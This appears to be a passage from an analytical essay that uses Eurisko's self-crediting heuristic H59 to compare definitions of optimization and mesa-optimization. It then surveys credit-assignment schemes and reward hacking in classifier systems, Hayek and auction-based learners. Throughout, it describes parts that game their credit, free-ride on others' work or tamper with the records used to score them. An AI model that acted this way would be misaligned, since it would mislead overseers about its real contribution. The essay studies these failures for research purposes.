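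H59 had one loophole to exploit, and a fixed rule exploited it almost perfectly. Under the same model, this could have changed if Lenat had patched one credit loophole after another, each needing a different trick to exploit. $N$ would then have grown, and a heuristic that could look for new tricks would have become a better use of effort. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable simplifications. One is that the base optimizer splits its effort over all the situations in advance, whereas Eurisko could have kept producing a new fixed rule after each patch.

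According to "Risks from Learned Optimization", penalties on running time should discourage mesa-optimizers, while penalties on program length should encourage them, because a short search procedure can replace a long list of special cases. Eurisko applied both penalties. Individual rules were supposed to take about a minute, and a unit's MyWorth depended partly on how compact it was and how little computing time it had wasted. But the threshold version had only one special case to cover, so it was presumably both shorter and faster than a search.

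Another obstacle is what Hubinger and colleagues call *reachability*. A process that improves things by small steps tends to miss a good design if the designs around it are bad. To turn the threshold version into the trial-and-error version, Eurisko would have had to add code to store the old Worth, code to compare it with the new one and code to undo an edit. Each piece is useless without the others. A programmer could have written the trial-and-error version in an afternoon, but in the March run Eurisko varied H1 by editing one slot at a time, so it would have needed luck to acquire all three pieces together.

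### Which gap H59 exposes

Hubinger and colleagues divide the ways a learning system can go wrong into two problems. The *outer alignment problem* is the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended. The *inner alignment problem* is the gap between a mesa-optimizer's mesa-objective and the base objective. H59 looks like an example of the inner problem because it was a machine-made part that did not behave as intended, but whether it is one depends on Eurisko's base objective.

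If the base objective was credit, as Worth recorded it, H59 satisfied it about as well as a heuristic could, so there was no misalignment between H59 and the criterion that selected it. The criterion rewarded a name in a field, whereas Lenat wanted useful discoveries, which is an outer alignment failure. The paper's wording supports this reading, because the base objective is whatever criterion the base optimizer actually used to choose between systems. Between Lenat's interventions, that criterion was largely Worth.

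But Lenat did intervene during the fleet runs, and simulated battles also tested the program's ideas. One can therefore treat useful discovery as the real base objective and the credit rule as a quick internal estimate of it. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems this way. A slow outer measure based on ground truth, such as bankruptcy or reproductive fitness, trains and constrains a faster inner measure that may be misguided. On this reading, H59 received undeserved credit under the fast measure until Lenat, whose close watching served as the slow measure, noticed it.

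The second reading puts the fault inside Eurisko, but the fault still isn't an inner alignment failure in the paper's sense. Inner alignment is about the objective that a mesa-optimizer uses in its own search, and the credit rule was a scoring procedure that Eurisko applied to H59. If the faulty estimate was an objective at all, it was the objective of the rule base as a whole.

Neither reading gives H59 a mesa-objective, because both are about how Eurisko chose H59 and a mesa-objective is about how H59 chose what to do. Hubinger and colleagues write the relation between the two choices, for an idealized mesa-optimizer, as

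$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the learned algorithm and $\pi_\theta$ for the resulting policy. In the left-hand expression, the base optimizer picks the parameters whose policy scores best on the base objective. In the right-hand one, the mesa-optimizer picks its policy by its own objective. Eurisko did something roughly like the left-hand choice when it kept H59. The threshold version makes no right-hand choice, since its policy is simply the rule as written. Replacing Worth with useful discovery changes $O_{\text{base}}$ but doesn't add that choice. Because the left-hand expression depends only on the policy, a selection process that works this way can't detect whether the learned algorithm chose its policy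 by an objective of its own.

For the trial-and-error and forecasting versions, the choice of base objective does affect the diagnosis. Suppose the forecasting version ranks its edits by its own Worth. If Worth is the base objective, this heuristic is optimizing for what Eurisko selected it for. It then has no inner alignment problem, and the fault is still entirely in the mismatch between Worth and what Lenat intended.

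If useful discovery is the base objective, the same heuristic is misaligned in a way that Hubinger and colleagues illustrate with a cleaning robot. The robot's objective is to collect as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans well while the floor is the easiest source of dust, but then it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. They call this *instrumental alignment* because the robot does what its designers want only as a means of collecting dust. The heuristic would likewise make useful discoveries while they were the easiest way to raise its Worth, and would add itself to the list of discoverers once that was easier.

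## Other definitions of an optimizer and what they say about H59

The 2019 definition excludes H59 because H59 does no internal search, but several researchers think the definition shouldn't require search. Richard Ngo objects to the words "explicitly represented" because it is hard to say what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. The definition may therefore exclude humans, who were supposed to illustrate it. He also complains that the definition puts gradient descent, which only takes small steps downhill, in the same class as people who plan years ahead.

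Tom Everitt doubts that the internal objective matters as much as Hubinger and colleagues suggest. A tree grows as if it were trying to catch sunlight, and this description helps predict where its branches will go even if nothing in the tree compares branches. The description may also keep working in new conditions. A system that searches for ways to meet an objective can become unpredictable in new conditions, because its model of the world may no longer fit.

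*Clarifying mesa-optimization* questions whether there is a yes-or-no answer to whether a system is a mesa-optimizer. Its example is a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The grandmaster can't calculate much and relies on heuristics shaped by years of careful calculation. The post predicts that neural networks will contain a similar mixture of heuristics and fragments of search, with no point at which a network suddenly becomes a mesa-optimizer.

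A small variation on H59 shows how thin the line can be. Suppose that signing a conjecture that turns out well gains a heuristic 1 point of Worth, that signing a dud costs it 4, and that a conjecture's chance $p$ of turning out well is its own Worth divided by 1000. A heuristic could calculate what it should expect to gain by signing,

$$1 \cdot p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4$$

compare this with the zero it gets for not signing, and choose the better option. This is a search by expected Worth, although over only two options. But $5p - 4$ is positive exactly when $p$ is above 0.8, so the heuristic behaves just like the threshold version with a cut-off of 800. A programmer tidying up the code might replace the calculation with the number and never suspect that an objective had gone missing.

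A co-author of the 2019 paper replied to Everitt that any description of a system as pursuing an objective breaks down somewhere, and that it helps to know where. If a system makes its decisions by evaluating some quantity, we should expect trouble wherever that evaluation becomes disconnected from the rest of the system. If the cost of signing a dud rises from 4 to 9, the calculating heuristic, given the new figure, signs only above 900, while the threshold version stays at 800. The calculation also contains a quantity we can inspect, expected Worth, whereas the number 800 alone is compatible with several objectives or none. This is a good reason to care whether a system searches, but a weaker reason to reserve the word "optimizer" for systems that do.

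### Selecting and steering

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski responded to the 2019 definition by splitting the concept of an optimizer in two. A *selection* process can try any option in a space of possibilities, gets feedback on how good it is, and tries again until it settles on one. Only the final output matters. A heat-seeking missile is an example of *control*. It flies once, using its sensors to correct its course, and each correction affects which corrections it can make later. Hubinger and colleagues' definition included selection but excluded control, which Demski thought wasn't obviously right.

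Demski goes through examples that are increasingly like agents. A bottle cap has no sensors and nothing to act with. A thermostat measures the temperature and corrects it. A plant is like a very complicated thermostat, but it doesn't store its target in any one place. A guided missile may have a simple model of where its target is and still steer by formula, without comparing alternatives. A chess program is a controller, since every move in a real game counts, but it uses selection to choose its moves. Demski thinks things become agent-like somewhere before the chess program, while the 2019 definition applies only from the chess program onward.

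H59 belongs between the bottle cap and the thermostat. It had a sensor of sorts, because it read a conjecture's Worth, and it could act by adding its name to the list of discoverers. Unlike a thermostat, though, it didn't act on the quantity it measured. A heuristic that kept checking good conjectures and put its name back on any that had lost it would work like a thermostat, because it would check and change the same list.

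The trial-and-error version is harder to classify. It tries edits and keeps the ones that work, which resembles selection, but it tries them on Eurisko's live records, so a bad edit can actually lower its Worth or get it deleted before it can try another. Demski discusses a similar case, the *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. He treats it as control because the gambler wins or loses money on every pull. By that reasoning the trial-and-error version is mostly a controller, though being able to undo an edit gives it some of a selector's freedom to try options without lasting consequences. The forecasting version is like the chess program, since it compares edits in its model before making one on the live records.

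Demski later applied the distinction to learned systems, calling those that search *mesa-searchers* and those that steer in simpler ways *mesa-controllers*. Mesa-searchers seem more worrying because they could model the process that trained them and plan around it. But he thinks a mesa-controller can also be a concern if it has learned to learn, since it can then adapt to new situations after its training stops.

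Applying a pattern learned in training is simpler than this kind of learning, but easy to mistake for it. Demski imagines a system that predicts the weather in a place where rain tends to come in streaks. After each wet day it forecasts more rain, and its forecasts improve during a wet spell. The system is only using what it learned about streaks in training, though it may look as if it is learning about rain on the spot.

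The same problem affects the closed-bridge test for H59. A heuristic could contain a list of three fields where its name might earn credit, and an instruction to use the first one that Eurisko currently counts. If Lenat stopped counting the discoverer field, the heuristic would move to the next field on the list. Lenat might reasonably conclude that it had searched for a new loophole, even though the loophole was already in its code. A better test would be a repair that leaves open only loopholes that don't appear in the heuristic's code.

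Neural network researchers make a related distinction between *direct* and *amortised* optimization. A direct optimizer searches, at the moment of choice, for the action that best serves an objective. This is very close to the 2019 definition. An amortised optimizer goes straight from the situation to an answer, using a function that earlier optimization has shaped. Most of the computation happens during that earlier optimization, so the many later answers are quick.

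The threshold version is amortised in this sense, since Eurisko did the computationally heavy work of finding the rule. The grandmaster with one second to move is partly amortised too, but would start calculating if given ten minutes. H59 would behave exactly the same with ten times as much computing time.

### Disturbing H59

Alex Flint defines an *optimizing system* by its behavior rather than its mechanism. Such a system tends to move toward a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone overwrites its current estimate while it is running, it will still arrive at the right answer, whereas most programs would give a wrong answer or crash. A bottle cap is not an optimizing system because it does nothing to refill an empty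 bottle.

H59 by itself also fails. If Lenat had changed its Worth from 999 to 500, nothing in the code he describes would have reacted. If he had erased H59's name from an old conjecture, H59 would probably not have put the name back, since he describes it as acting on new conjectures.

The result changes if the system includes Eurisko's credit rule and a steady supply of new conjectures. Lenat gives no formula for how signing raised H59's Worth, so suppose that each good conjecture it signed closed a fifth of the gap between its Worth and 1000. Starting from 500, its Worth after $n$ signings would be

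$$W_n = 1000 - 500 \times 0.8^n$$

This gives 946 after 10 signings and 999 after 28. H59's Worth climbs back wherever we set it, as long as H59 survives and good conjectures keep coming. By Flint's definition, H59 and the credit rule together are an optimizing system whose target is a high Worth for H59.

This doesn't make H59 the part that optimizes, because a heuristic that actually helped to make good discoveries would recover from the same disturbance in the same way. Flint thinks that for some optimizing systems, such as trees, it makes no sense to ask which part does the optimizing and which part is being optimized. The same may be true of H59 and the credit rule, although we can at least see that H59 supplies its name and the credit rule raises its score.

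Flint also asks whether a tiny change can give a system a different target. It can for H59, because if the name in its code were "H7", the same arrangement would raise H7's Worth instead. Eurisko was already making edits of this kind in the March run, when a copy of H1 proposed tasks that were credited to its parent. Changing the name in H59 changes only which heuristic gets the credit, so the ease of redirecting it need not mean that H59 has a goal, even though a robot with a goal stored in memory is similarly easy to redirect.

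Under Flint's definition, a system is a stronger optimizer if it can recover from more kinds of disturbance. A barrier can stop a ball from rolling to the bottom of a valley, but a robot designed to get the ball there can lift it over the barrier. Lenat's repair was such a barrier. The threshold version combined with the credit rule recovers from a lowered score but not from a repair that stops its signature from counting. The forecasting version might recover from both. Flint's test can therefore separate the two versions if the disturbances include changes to the credit rule.

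The most common objection is that this definition includes too much. It counts a ball in a valley as an optimizer, along with any other system that has an *attractor*, a state toward which the system tends from a range of starting points. *Defining optimization*, by researchers in agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are), accepts that attractors are optimizers and reserves the word "agent" for the more interesting ones.

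### Nine bits, and where they came from

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky measures optimization using the probability that a random pick from the possible outcomes would be at least as good as the actual one. A lower probability means more optimization, and the amount in bits is the base-two logarithm of the probability's reciprocal. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of reaching the second-best of eight outcomes, which is worth $\log_2(8/2) = 2$ bits because two of the eight are at least that good.

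If every whole-number Worth from 0 to 1000 is equally likely, two of the 1001 values are at least 999, and H59's score is worth

$$\log_2 \frac{1001}{2} \approx 8.97 \text{ bits}$$

On a continuous scale, the figure is 9.97 bits, because only the top thousandth of the range is as good. A result at the very top of a continuous scale gets infinitely many bits, an oddity that comes up in *draft introduction to optimization*. A Worth of exactly 1000 would therefore get infinitely many bits on a continuous scale but about 10 on a discrete one.

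The assumption that all scores are equally likely matters more than the choice of scale. If one in fifty of the heuristics Eurisko tended to write would have scored 999, H59's score would provide only 5.6 bits. Lenat says H59 was one of the first heuristics Eurisko synthesized, which is a little surprising if the chance of such a score was one in 500. Eurisko may have been lucky, but it is at least as likely that its credit rule made very high scores easy to get.

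The number of bits also depends on what we count as good. H59 was nearly the best possible heuristic when ranked by Worth, but it may have been among the worst when ranked by contribution to useful discoveries, in which case the same behaviour would get close to zero bits.

None of this identifies which process did the optimizing. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky separates optimizing processes from their products. A beaver builds dams and a bee builds hives, but neither worked out how, and a beaver can't work out how to build a hive. Natural selection did most of the designing. H59's nine bits measure how unusual its score was, and, like the beaver's dam, they could be the product of another process, such as one that generated about 500 heuristics blindly and kept the best.

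We can't give H59 a share by looking at its individual choices without counting Eurisko's work again, because H59 makes those choices by following a rule that Eurisko selected for making them well. Suppose H59 faces eight conjectures and correctly decides whether to sign each one. Random signing would do as well once in 256 attempts, so the choices are worth 8 bits, but we would already have counted those bits as Eurisko's work.

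We can more reasonably attribute bits to a heuristic when it produces them in situations where Eurisko never tested it, because Eurisko may have selected its ability to search but can't have selected the answer it finds there. Suppose Lenat closes the discoverer loophole, and exactly one of the 57 kinds of slot in the March trace now brings credit when a name is put in it. A forecasting heuristic that finds the right slot has gained $\log_2 57 \approx 5.8$ bits.

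H59 also differs from the beaver in that it could alter the records Eurisko used to judge it. Yudkowsky points out that genes very rarely change how natural selection itself works, so selection stays protected while its products become more complicated. Eurisko had no such protection until Lenat added the meta-level.

### Agents, devices and changed incentives

In *Agents and Devices*, Laurent Orseau and co-authors compare two ways of describing a system. A *device* description states which output follows each input, and an *agent* description states what the system is trying to maximize. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable it is that the system is an agent, given its behaviour $h$:

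$$P(\text{agent} \mid h) = \frac{P(h \mid \text{agent})\,P(\text{agent})}{P(h \mid \text{agent})\,P(\text{agent}) + P(h \mid \text{device})\,P(\text{device})}$$

The device description of H59 is "if the conjecture's Worth is high, add the name". The obvious agent description is "maximize your own Worth", plus an account of how Eurisko assigns credit. While the loophole is open, both descriptions predict the same signatures, so observing those signatures barely changes the probability of either one. A preference for simple descriptions then favours the device description.

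Closing the loophole breaks the tie between the device description and the agent description. Suppose H59 keeps signing, and each further signature has a probability of 0.99 under the device description but only 0.1 under the agent description, because an agent would probably look for something more rewarding. Five more signatures then make the agent description about a hundred thousand times less likely relative to the device description. But an agent that wants its name on good conjectures would also keep signing, so the calculation has to include that goal as well.

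*Discovering Agents*, by Zachary Kenton and co-authors, offers a more direct test: an agent is, roughly, a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world in a different way. For H59, the test is whether it would act differently if signing a conjecture lowered its Worth. The code Lenat describes would keep signing. The trial-and-error version would stop after its Worth fell, and the forecasting version would stop as soon as its model included the change.

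The answer for H59 changes if we let Eurisko start again under the new rule. A heuristic that signed good conjectures would then get a low Worth, and Eurisko would probably keep a different heuristic. H59 together with the process that made it does adapt, just as a thermostat's designer would have wired it differently if the heater had cooled the room. To find out whether H59 itself adapts, we have to stop Eurisko from creating and deleting heuristics during the test.

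Matt MacDermott and co-authors measure how goal-directed a system is instead of sorting systems into agents and non-agents. Their *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* is a measure of how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For a goal $U$ and a single decision $d$ among $|D|$ options in situation $s$, it is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi'(d \mid s) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right]$$

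Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, and $\pi'$ ranges over policies that achieve some level of success at $U$ and are otherwise as random as possible. The randomness keeps assumptions beyond the goal out of the prediction.

A heuristic that always signs gets the maximum score for a goal that signing serves. The best prediction gives signing a probability of 1, so with two options the score is $\log 1 - \log \tfrac{1}{2} = \log 2$, or about 0.69. A heuristic that signs nine times out of ten gets about 0.37. One that never signs also gets $\log 2$, for the goal of keeping its name off conjectures. If we can choose the goal after seeing the behaviour, any perfectly consistent reflex can reach the maximum.

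Fixing the goal in advance makes the measure more informative. If the goal is a high Worth for H59, the threshold version can score $\log 2$ while the loophole is open. After a repair that leaves signatures with no effect on Worth, this goal no longer helps us predict whether H59 will sign, so the score drops to 0 even though H59's code hasn't changed. The score therefore depends on the code and its surroundings together.

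A heuristic that experiments can even look less goal-directed than one that doesn't. When the trial-and-error version tries an edit that lowers its Worth, the edit counts against the hypothesis that its goal is to increase its Worth, unless the model of its situation accounts for the value of what it learns from the edit.

### The four versions compared

The table applies each definition to the four versions of the heuristic. It takes each version on its own, without letting Eurisko replace it, except in the row for Flint's test, which includes the credit rule.

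| Definition | Unconditional | Threshold | Trial-and-error | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal search (2019) | No: a reflex | No: one test, no comparison of options | Yes: keeps edits that raise its Worth | Yes: ranks edits by predicted Worth |
| Selection | No: considers one action | No: considers one action at a time | Partly: can undo edits, but every trial counts | Yes: compares edits before making one |
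| Control | No: senses nothing relevant | Barely: senses and acts, without feedback | Yes: steers by its own Worth | Yes: chooses each real edit to raise its Worth |
| Return after disturbance | Doubtful: signing duds may get it deleted | Yes for a lowered score, no for a repair | Yes, and for repairs if another edit it can try works | Yes, and for repairs that its model covers |
| Bits of optimization | Probably few: it also signs duds | About 9, mostly from Eurisko | Varies: experiments can cost it Worth | Potentially high, some of it its own |
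| Agent or device | Device: one short rule explains everything | Device: a short rule explains as much as a goal | Agent, once it has responded to changes | Agent, once it has responded to changes |
| Adapts to changed incentives | No: signs regardless | No: the cut-off stays put | Yes: after its Worth falls | Yes: once its model includes the change |
| Maximum-entropy goal-directedness | Maximum, for the goal of signing | Maximum, for the goal of signing good work | Often lower while it experiments | High, if the goal is its predicted Worth |

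The entries for the forecasting version assume that its model of Eurisko is accurate. With an inaccurate model, it would still rank edits by predicted Worth and be an optimizer by the 2019 definition. But its Worth might never recover from a disturbance, and it might end up with fewer bits than the threshold version.

### Why behavioural tests are more generous

With an accurate model, the forecasting version fits every definition well. The definitions differ mostly on the threshold version, which matches Lenat's description. That version fits well when the test is its score, its recovery after someone lowers that score, or whether it behaves as a goal would predict, but poorly when the test is what it computes or how it responds to a new credit rule.

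Eurisko kept heuristics that gained Worth, so the surviving heuristics tend to behave as if they were optimizing for Worth, regardless of how they work internally. A test of how well behaviour fits that goal can therefore easily mistake the effects of Eurisko's search for optimization by H59.

Everitt, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, would not see this as a mistake. On Dennett's view, it is fair to say that a tree tries to catch sunlight, whether the tree did the computation or evolution did it in advance. That view seems right for predicting what H59 would do next in an unchanged Eurisko, and hearing "it wants credit" would have helped Lenat while he was still puzzled by its score. It would have helped him less when he was choosing a repair, because he then needed to know whether H59 would look for a way around it.

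Behavioural tests also leave the observer more room to find a goal. A trivial behavioural objective is always available, and the observer can count the credit rule as part of the system, which may supply feedback that the heuristic lacks. *Defining optimization* doesn't treat such trivial objectives as a serious threat to the idea of a definition, but it says a good definition should deal with them.

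Kenton and co-authors' test avoids much of this trouble and doesn't require anyone to recognize a search in the code. Researchers could also try it on the recovered version of Eurisko, if that version ever produces a self-crediting heuristic. They would stop the program from making, editing or deleting heuristics, change the credit rule so that putting a heuristic's name in the discoverer field lowers that heuristic's Worth, and let the heuristic run. If Lenat's description of H59 is complete, a heuristic like it would keep putting its name on good conjectures while its Worth fell to zero.

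## Experiments with systems whose parts compete for credit

Suppose a program made of rules needs both rule A and rule B to produce a conjecture worth 900 points. The program divides the points equally among the rules named as contributors, so A and B get 450 each. If a third rule, C, adds its name without having contributed, all three get 300. C gains at the expense of A and B, and the conjecture is unchanged.

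### Better ways to divide 900 points

One alternative is *difference credit*, which is the value $G$ of the result with a part, minus its value without that part:

$$D_i = G(\text{all parts}) - G(\text{all parts except } i)$$

Without A there is no conjecture, so A gets $900 - 0 = 900$, and so does B. Without C the conjecture is still worth 900, so C gets 0. These credits add up to 1,800, twice what the conjecture is worth, so they aren't shares of its value.

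*Shapley values*, from game theory, are the parts' shares of the total value. To calculate them, we add the parts one at a time, credit each part with the increase in value when it joins, and average over all possible orders. Three parts can join in six orders. The 900 points appear when the later of A and B joins, which is A in three orders and B in the other three, so A and B get 450 each and C gets 0.

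The two methods disagree more sharply when parts can replace each other. Suppose instead that C is a working copy of A, so that the conjecture needs B and either A or C. Removing only A or only C changes nothing, so difference credit gives A and C 0 each and B 900. Shapley values give A and C 150 each and B 600. A program that deleted every rule with no difference credit would delete both A and C and lose the conjecture.

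Difference credit has a different advantage. Part $i$ can raise its own credit only by raising the value of the whole, because the subtracted term leaves $i$ out and nothing $i$ does can change it. Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer used difference credit, which they called a *difference utility*, to train groups of learning programs. One of their test problems was a bar that is enjoyable only if it isn't too crowded. Suppose an evening is worth $x e^{-x/6}$ in total when $x$ people come. A thirteenth guest lowers the total from 1.62 to 1.49, so that guest's difference utility is $-0.13$. But an equal share of the total is still worth 0.11 to the guest, so equal division rewards joining the crowd. Wolpert and Tumer reported that learners trained on difference utilities did much better as a group than learners trained on equal shares.

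### Mispricing and editable records

C's 300 points could come from either a *faulty credit rule*, which rewards something other than contribution, or an *editable record*, which lets a part change the data the program uses to calculate credit.

A program can have either fault without the other. Suppose it keeps a protected log of which rules were active when a conjecture appeared, and divides the credit equally among them. C can't write in the log, but it still gets 300 points if it was active when the conjecture appeared. Now suppose the program uses difference credit but stores its estimate of "value without C" where C can write. If C changes that number from 900 to 0, its difference credit becomes $900 - 0 = 900$, three times what it got under the equal split, so the better formula has increased the reward for editing the record.

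Shapley values have the same weakness, since a program that can't rerun its work has to store an estimate for every combination of parts. Lenat added a protected layer after H59 to address this second fault, but a protected layer that divided credit badly would still have been exploitable.

### Applying a definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal test for whether a measure is safe to optimize. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the true value of a policy $\pi$ and $J_2(\pi)$ its score on the proxy, the measure actually used. The pair is *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

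$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

and is otherwise *unhackable*. In other words, a proxy is unhackable if no change of policy can raise the score while lowering the true value. Ties are allowed.

To apply this to C, we need to list its options. The table gives four, including some honest work on a small conjecture of its own, worth 200. The true value is the total worth of the conjectures.

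| What C does | True value | C's equal share | C's difference credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Signs A and B's conjecture | 900 | 300 | 0 |
| Makes its own conjecture | 1,100 | 200 | 200 |
| Overwrites the estimate of "value without C" | 900 | 0 | 900 |

If C can only do nothing or sign, the equal split is unhackable, because signing raises C's credit but leaves the true value at 900, and hacking requires the true value to fall. If signing used up computing time worth even one point, the split would be hackable. It also becomes hackable once C can make its own conjecture, because signing then earns C more credit than conjecturing (300 against 200) but produces less value. The damage done by a free-riding rule may therefore be mostly the loss of useful work that it, or a rule in its place, would otherwise have done.

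Difference credit is unhackable over the first three options, and it also meets a much stricter standard. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can include every kind of random choice, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Their example of a cleaning robot shows why randomness matters. Cleaning each of three rooms is worth 1 point to the owner, but the robot scores points only for the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. But if the robot can also clean the attic with a probability of one half, switching to that policy from cleaning only the kitchen raises its score from 0 to 0.5 and lowers the value to the owner from 1 to 0.5. Difference credit meets the stricter standard because it equals the true value minus an amount that C can't affect, so the two always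 rank C's policies in the same order.

That condition fails in the last row of the table, where C can overwrite the estimate and so change the subtracted amount. Overwriting earns C more credit than making a conjecture worth 200. Skalse and colleagues call interference with the process that generates rewards *reward tampering* and treat it as a special case of reward hacking. They point out that a reward function could in principle prohibit all tampering, as long as the state it takes as input includes the tampering's effects. For C, that would mean penalizing it for overwriting estimates. But the program would then need another record of the overwriting that C can't edit.

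Under a later definition, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), reward hacking occurs when the policy that scores best on the proxy has a lower true value than a base policy, such as what people typically do. The proxy must also correlate with the true reward under the base policy, which a one-off example can't show. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. With the first three options and an equal split, C's best-scoring policy is to sign. This is worse than a base policy of making its own conjecture but no worse than one of doing nothing. So whether C is hacking depends on what we would have expected it to do.

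### Holland's bucket brigade

John Holland's classifier systems, where the parasitic rules of the 1970s arose, consist of many small rules called *classifiers*. Each has a condition and an action, and they communicate by posting messages on a shared list. Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, describes how they earn credit, which he calls *strength*:

1. Every rule whose condition matches the current messages makes a bid, $b = c\,r\,s$, where $s$ is its strength, $r$ is how specific its condition is, and $c$ is a constant such as $1/8$.
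2. The highest bidders post their messages, and each one's strength falls by the amount of its bid.
3. Each winning bid goes to the rules whose messages triggered the bidder, in equal parts.
4. When the environment pays a reward, all rules active at that moment get equal fractions of it.

Suppose rule A sets up a situation in which rule B can earn 100 points. Both start with a strength of 100, and each bids a tenth of its strength. On the first run, B pays A 10 and collects 100, finishing at 190. A pays 10 and receives 10, so it stays at 100. On the second run, B bids 19 and A rises to 109. Credit therefore moves back one step each time the sequence repeats. With enough repetitions, both rules approach a strength of 1,000, at which B's bid of 100 equals its reward and A's bid equals what it receives from B.

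Holland considers a rule that would "parasitize" this arrangement by posting the message B responds to without changing the environment as B requires. B has a second condition that checks the environment, so B often fails to act, and the parasite then loses the strength it bid and gets nothing back. If this happens every time, the parasite loses a tenth of its strength at each attempt and falls from 100 to below 10 after 22 attempts. The bucket brigade thus removes this parasite without any part of the system having to identify it.

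The defence fails if the parasite is active at the same time as A. A then prepares the environment, B acts, and A and the parasite each get half of B's bid of 100. Each settles at a strength of 500. Classifier systems also breed new rules from strong ones, so copies of the parasite may appear. With nine parasites, A would get only 10 points from each of B's bids. A worse rule could then outbid A, and the system might lose the whole sequence. Holland calls simultaneous activity "more interesting" but sets it aside.

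His argument about parasites is theoretical. A search found no published experiment that put a free-riding rule into a classifier system and measured its strength over time. But equal splits persisted in later designs. The system in *On using ZCS in a Simulated Continuous Double-Auction Market* divides rewards evenly among the rules in its active set and taxes rules that matched the situation but aren't in that set. A rule that merely agrees with a good decision gets the same share as one the decision depended on.

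### Property rights and conservation of money

Eric Baum's Hayek machine replaced these shared payments with strict ownership. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a population of small programs, called agents, that each hold money. At each step, an auction decides which agent may act on the world. Each agent bids a number it calculates from the current state, or all its money if that is less. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner, acts, and collects any reward from the world plus the next winner's bid. Agents with enough money produce mutated offspring and take a share of their profits. An agent whose money falls below its starting capital is removed.

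Baum and Durdanovic require that everything has an owner, that transactions are voluntary, and that whatever one agent pays, another receives. These rules stop parasites. Suppose a useful agent would bid 50 for the world in its present state. A parasite has to bid at least 51 to act first. It then does nothing, so the useful agent still bids 50, and the parasite loses at least 1. It also pays a small tax on its computing time. In a classifier system, the parasite could collect a share of one agent's payment to another without having to outbid the agent being paid.

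They name Eurisko and Holland's systems among those that don't enforce such property rights, and argue that agents in these systems can earn money while harming the system. They cite Miller and Drexler's *Comparative Ecology* (1988), which compared Eurisko with markets and biological ecosystems as ways of evolving competent programs.

Hayek's main test was to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time. Its agents started as random code and were rewarded only for a completed copy. When the language included a function that counts correctly placed blocks, Hayek solved practically all problems with 100 blocks, and its best run solved almost 90 percent of those with 200. Competing methods solved problems with at most 8 blocks.

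Baum and Durdanovic also ran versions that broke the rules by allowing various ways of creating money, and the system learned to exploit these instead of solving the hard problems. This is the closest thing in this literature to a repeatable version of H59, since selection on a faulty score produced agents that raised the score without doing the work. Baum and Durdanovic give no figures for these runs and don't describe what the agents that created money did.

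A version of Hayek with weaker property rights never solved problems with more than six blocks. In normal Hayek, an owner can keep the world by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. In the altered version, an agent's chance of winning was proportional to its bid, so an owner that bid 90 against a rival's 10 would lose the world one time in ten.

Insecure ownership may not be the only cause of this large drop. Random auctions also let poor agents interrupt long sequences of good moves. If the right agent wins 90 percent of the time, a sequence of 50 auctions goes perfectly only about once in 200 attempts. A better test would let agents take each other's money while still giving every auction to the highest bidder.

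Hayek's results have also been hard to reproduce. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber rebuilt a later version of Hayek in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, and it typically stalled after reaching stacks of 5 blocks. When they added five good agents by hand, it reached 20 blocks within 800 problems, but allowing those agents to have offspring made progress much slower. The offspring always won the auctions and disrupted a solution that already worked. This isn't an exact replication, because they had changed several details, including the size of the rewards. But it shows that a sound payment rule may remove bad agents too slowly to prevent them from doing damage.

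The same paper describes an intermediate design that shows how an editable record differs from mispricing. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 PSALMs conserved credit but let agents take actions that transferred it, so agents could steal from each other even though the total remained correct. Hayek's agents had no action that rewrote their own wealth, so the system's success is evidence that better pricing helps when the record is protected.

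Baum and Durdanovic also tried a system closer to Eurisko, in which agents wrote other agents. A creator received a tenth of its offspring's profits, so it could prosper only if they did. After a week, this version performed 30 to 50 percent better than a control in which the researchers discarded what the creators wrote and used random mutations instead. However, the creators took a lot of computation to run, and the system did no better overall than the simpler Hayek.

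### Auctions between trained networks

In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Chang, Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt this kind of economy with neural networks. Each part, which they call a *primitive*, can make one fixed change to the world. Its bid comes from a network that reinforcement learning trains to raise the primitive's own profit. They used a *Vickrey auction*, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. In a single Vickrey auction, the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you, whatever others do.

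When auctions follow one another, the profit of a primitive that wins at time $t$ is

$$U_t = r_t + \gamma\, b^{\text{highest}}_{t+1} - b^{\text{second}}_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward from the world and $\gamma$ is a discount for delay. The seller receives the next auction's highest bid, but the buyer in that auction pays only the second-highest, so the difference is new money. Suppose the top two bids are always 0.8 and 0.6 and there is no discount. Every handover then brings the seller a profit of 0.2 even if the primitives are just undoing each other's work. After ten handovers they have made 2.0 between them without any reward from the world.

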